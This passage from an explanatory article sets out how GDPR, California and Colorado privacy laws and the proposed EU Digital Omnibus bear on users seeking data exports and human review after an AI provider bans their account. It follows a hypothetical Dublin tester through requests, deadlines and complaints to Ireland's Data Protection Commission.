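The Digital Omnibus proposal would also weaken some of these rights if the EU adopts it. It would allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. Providers could then defend automated bans more easily, though users could still ask for human review afterwards.

The proposal would also let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might use this against someone who wants evidence for a lawsuit over a ban. The user could reply that the right exists to let people check whether a provider's data about them is accurate.

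In the United States, the closest equivalent is the California Consumer Privacy Act. California residents can request their personal information in a format they can take elsewhere, where technically feasible. The company has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45 days.

California offers much less protection against automated bans. From January 2027, its rules on automated decisions give people rights to notice, an explanation and, in some cases, an opt-out. But they cover only decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care. Deactivating a driver's account could count as a decision about work, but closing a chatbot account usually would not.

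The tester in Denver can't use California's law. Colorado has a privacy law with similar access rights, but it excludes people acting in a commercial capacity, so it probably doesn't cover a freelancer's work account. The tester can still try OpenAI's portal, since the company's figures include requests from users worldwide.

### From a ban to an export

Suppose OpenAI closes the Dublin tester's personal account on Monday 11 January 2027. The next day the tester appeals, requests an export through the Privacy Portal and emails a letter to OpenAI's address for privacy requests. Sending the three separately reduces the risk that OpenAI treats a rejected appeal as its answer to the export request and the letter too.

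In the letter, the tester asks for the safety flags and any notes on the account, which the standard export may leave out. The tester also asks whether software alone made the decision and, if so, requests an explanation and a human review. If a person decided, the tester asks what that person examined. The tester also asks OpenAI to preserve the relevant conversations in case the tester needs them in court.

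| Date in 2027 | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 19 January | The export should have arrived, under OpenAI's own seven-day limit |
| 12 February | OpenAI must answer the letter or explain why it needs more time |
| 12 April | Last day for an answer if OpenAI extends the deadline by two months |

The first date is OpenAI's own estimate, and the other two come from the GDPR. OpenAI can extend the deadline only if the requests are complex or numerous.

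When the export arrives, the tester should download it immediately and check that it includes the conversation about the client's server. The tester can then add that conversation and the client's written permission to the appeal. If OpenAI replies that a person reviewed the account but gives no details, the tester should dispute this in writing. The Uber drivers lost their first case because they did not challenge a similar statement.

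If OpenAI misses the February deadline without explanation, the tester can complain free of charge to Ireland's Data Protection Commission or go to court. The commission must report on its progress within three months. It can order OpenAI to hand over the data, and if it finds that Article 22 applied, it can require a proper human review. The reviewer might still uphold the ban, but the tester would have the archive and could continue working with another provider. The tester should ask OpenAI to delete its copy only once the dispute is over.
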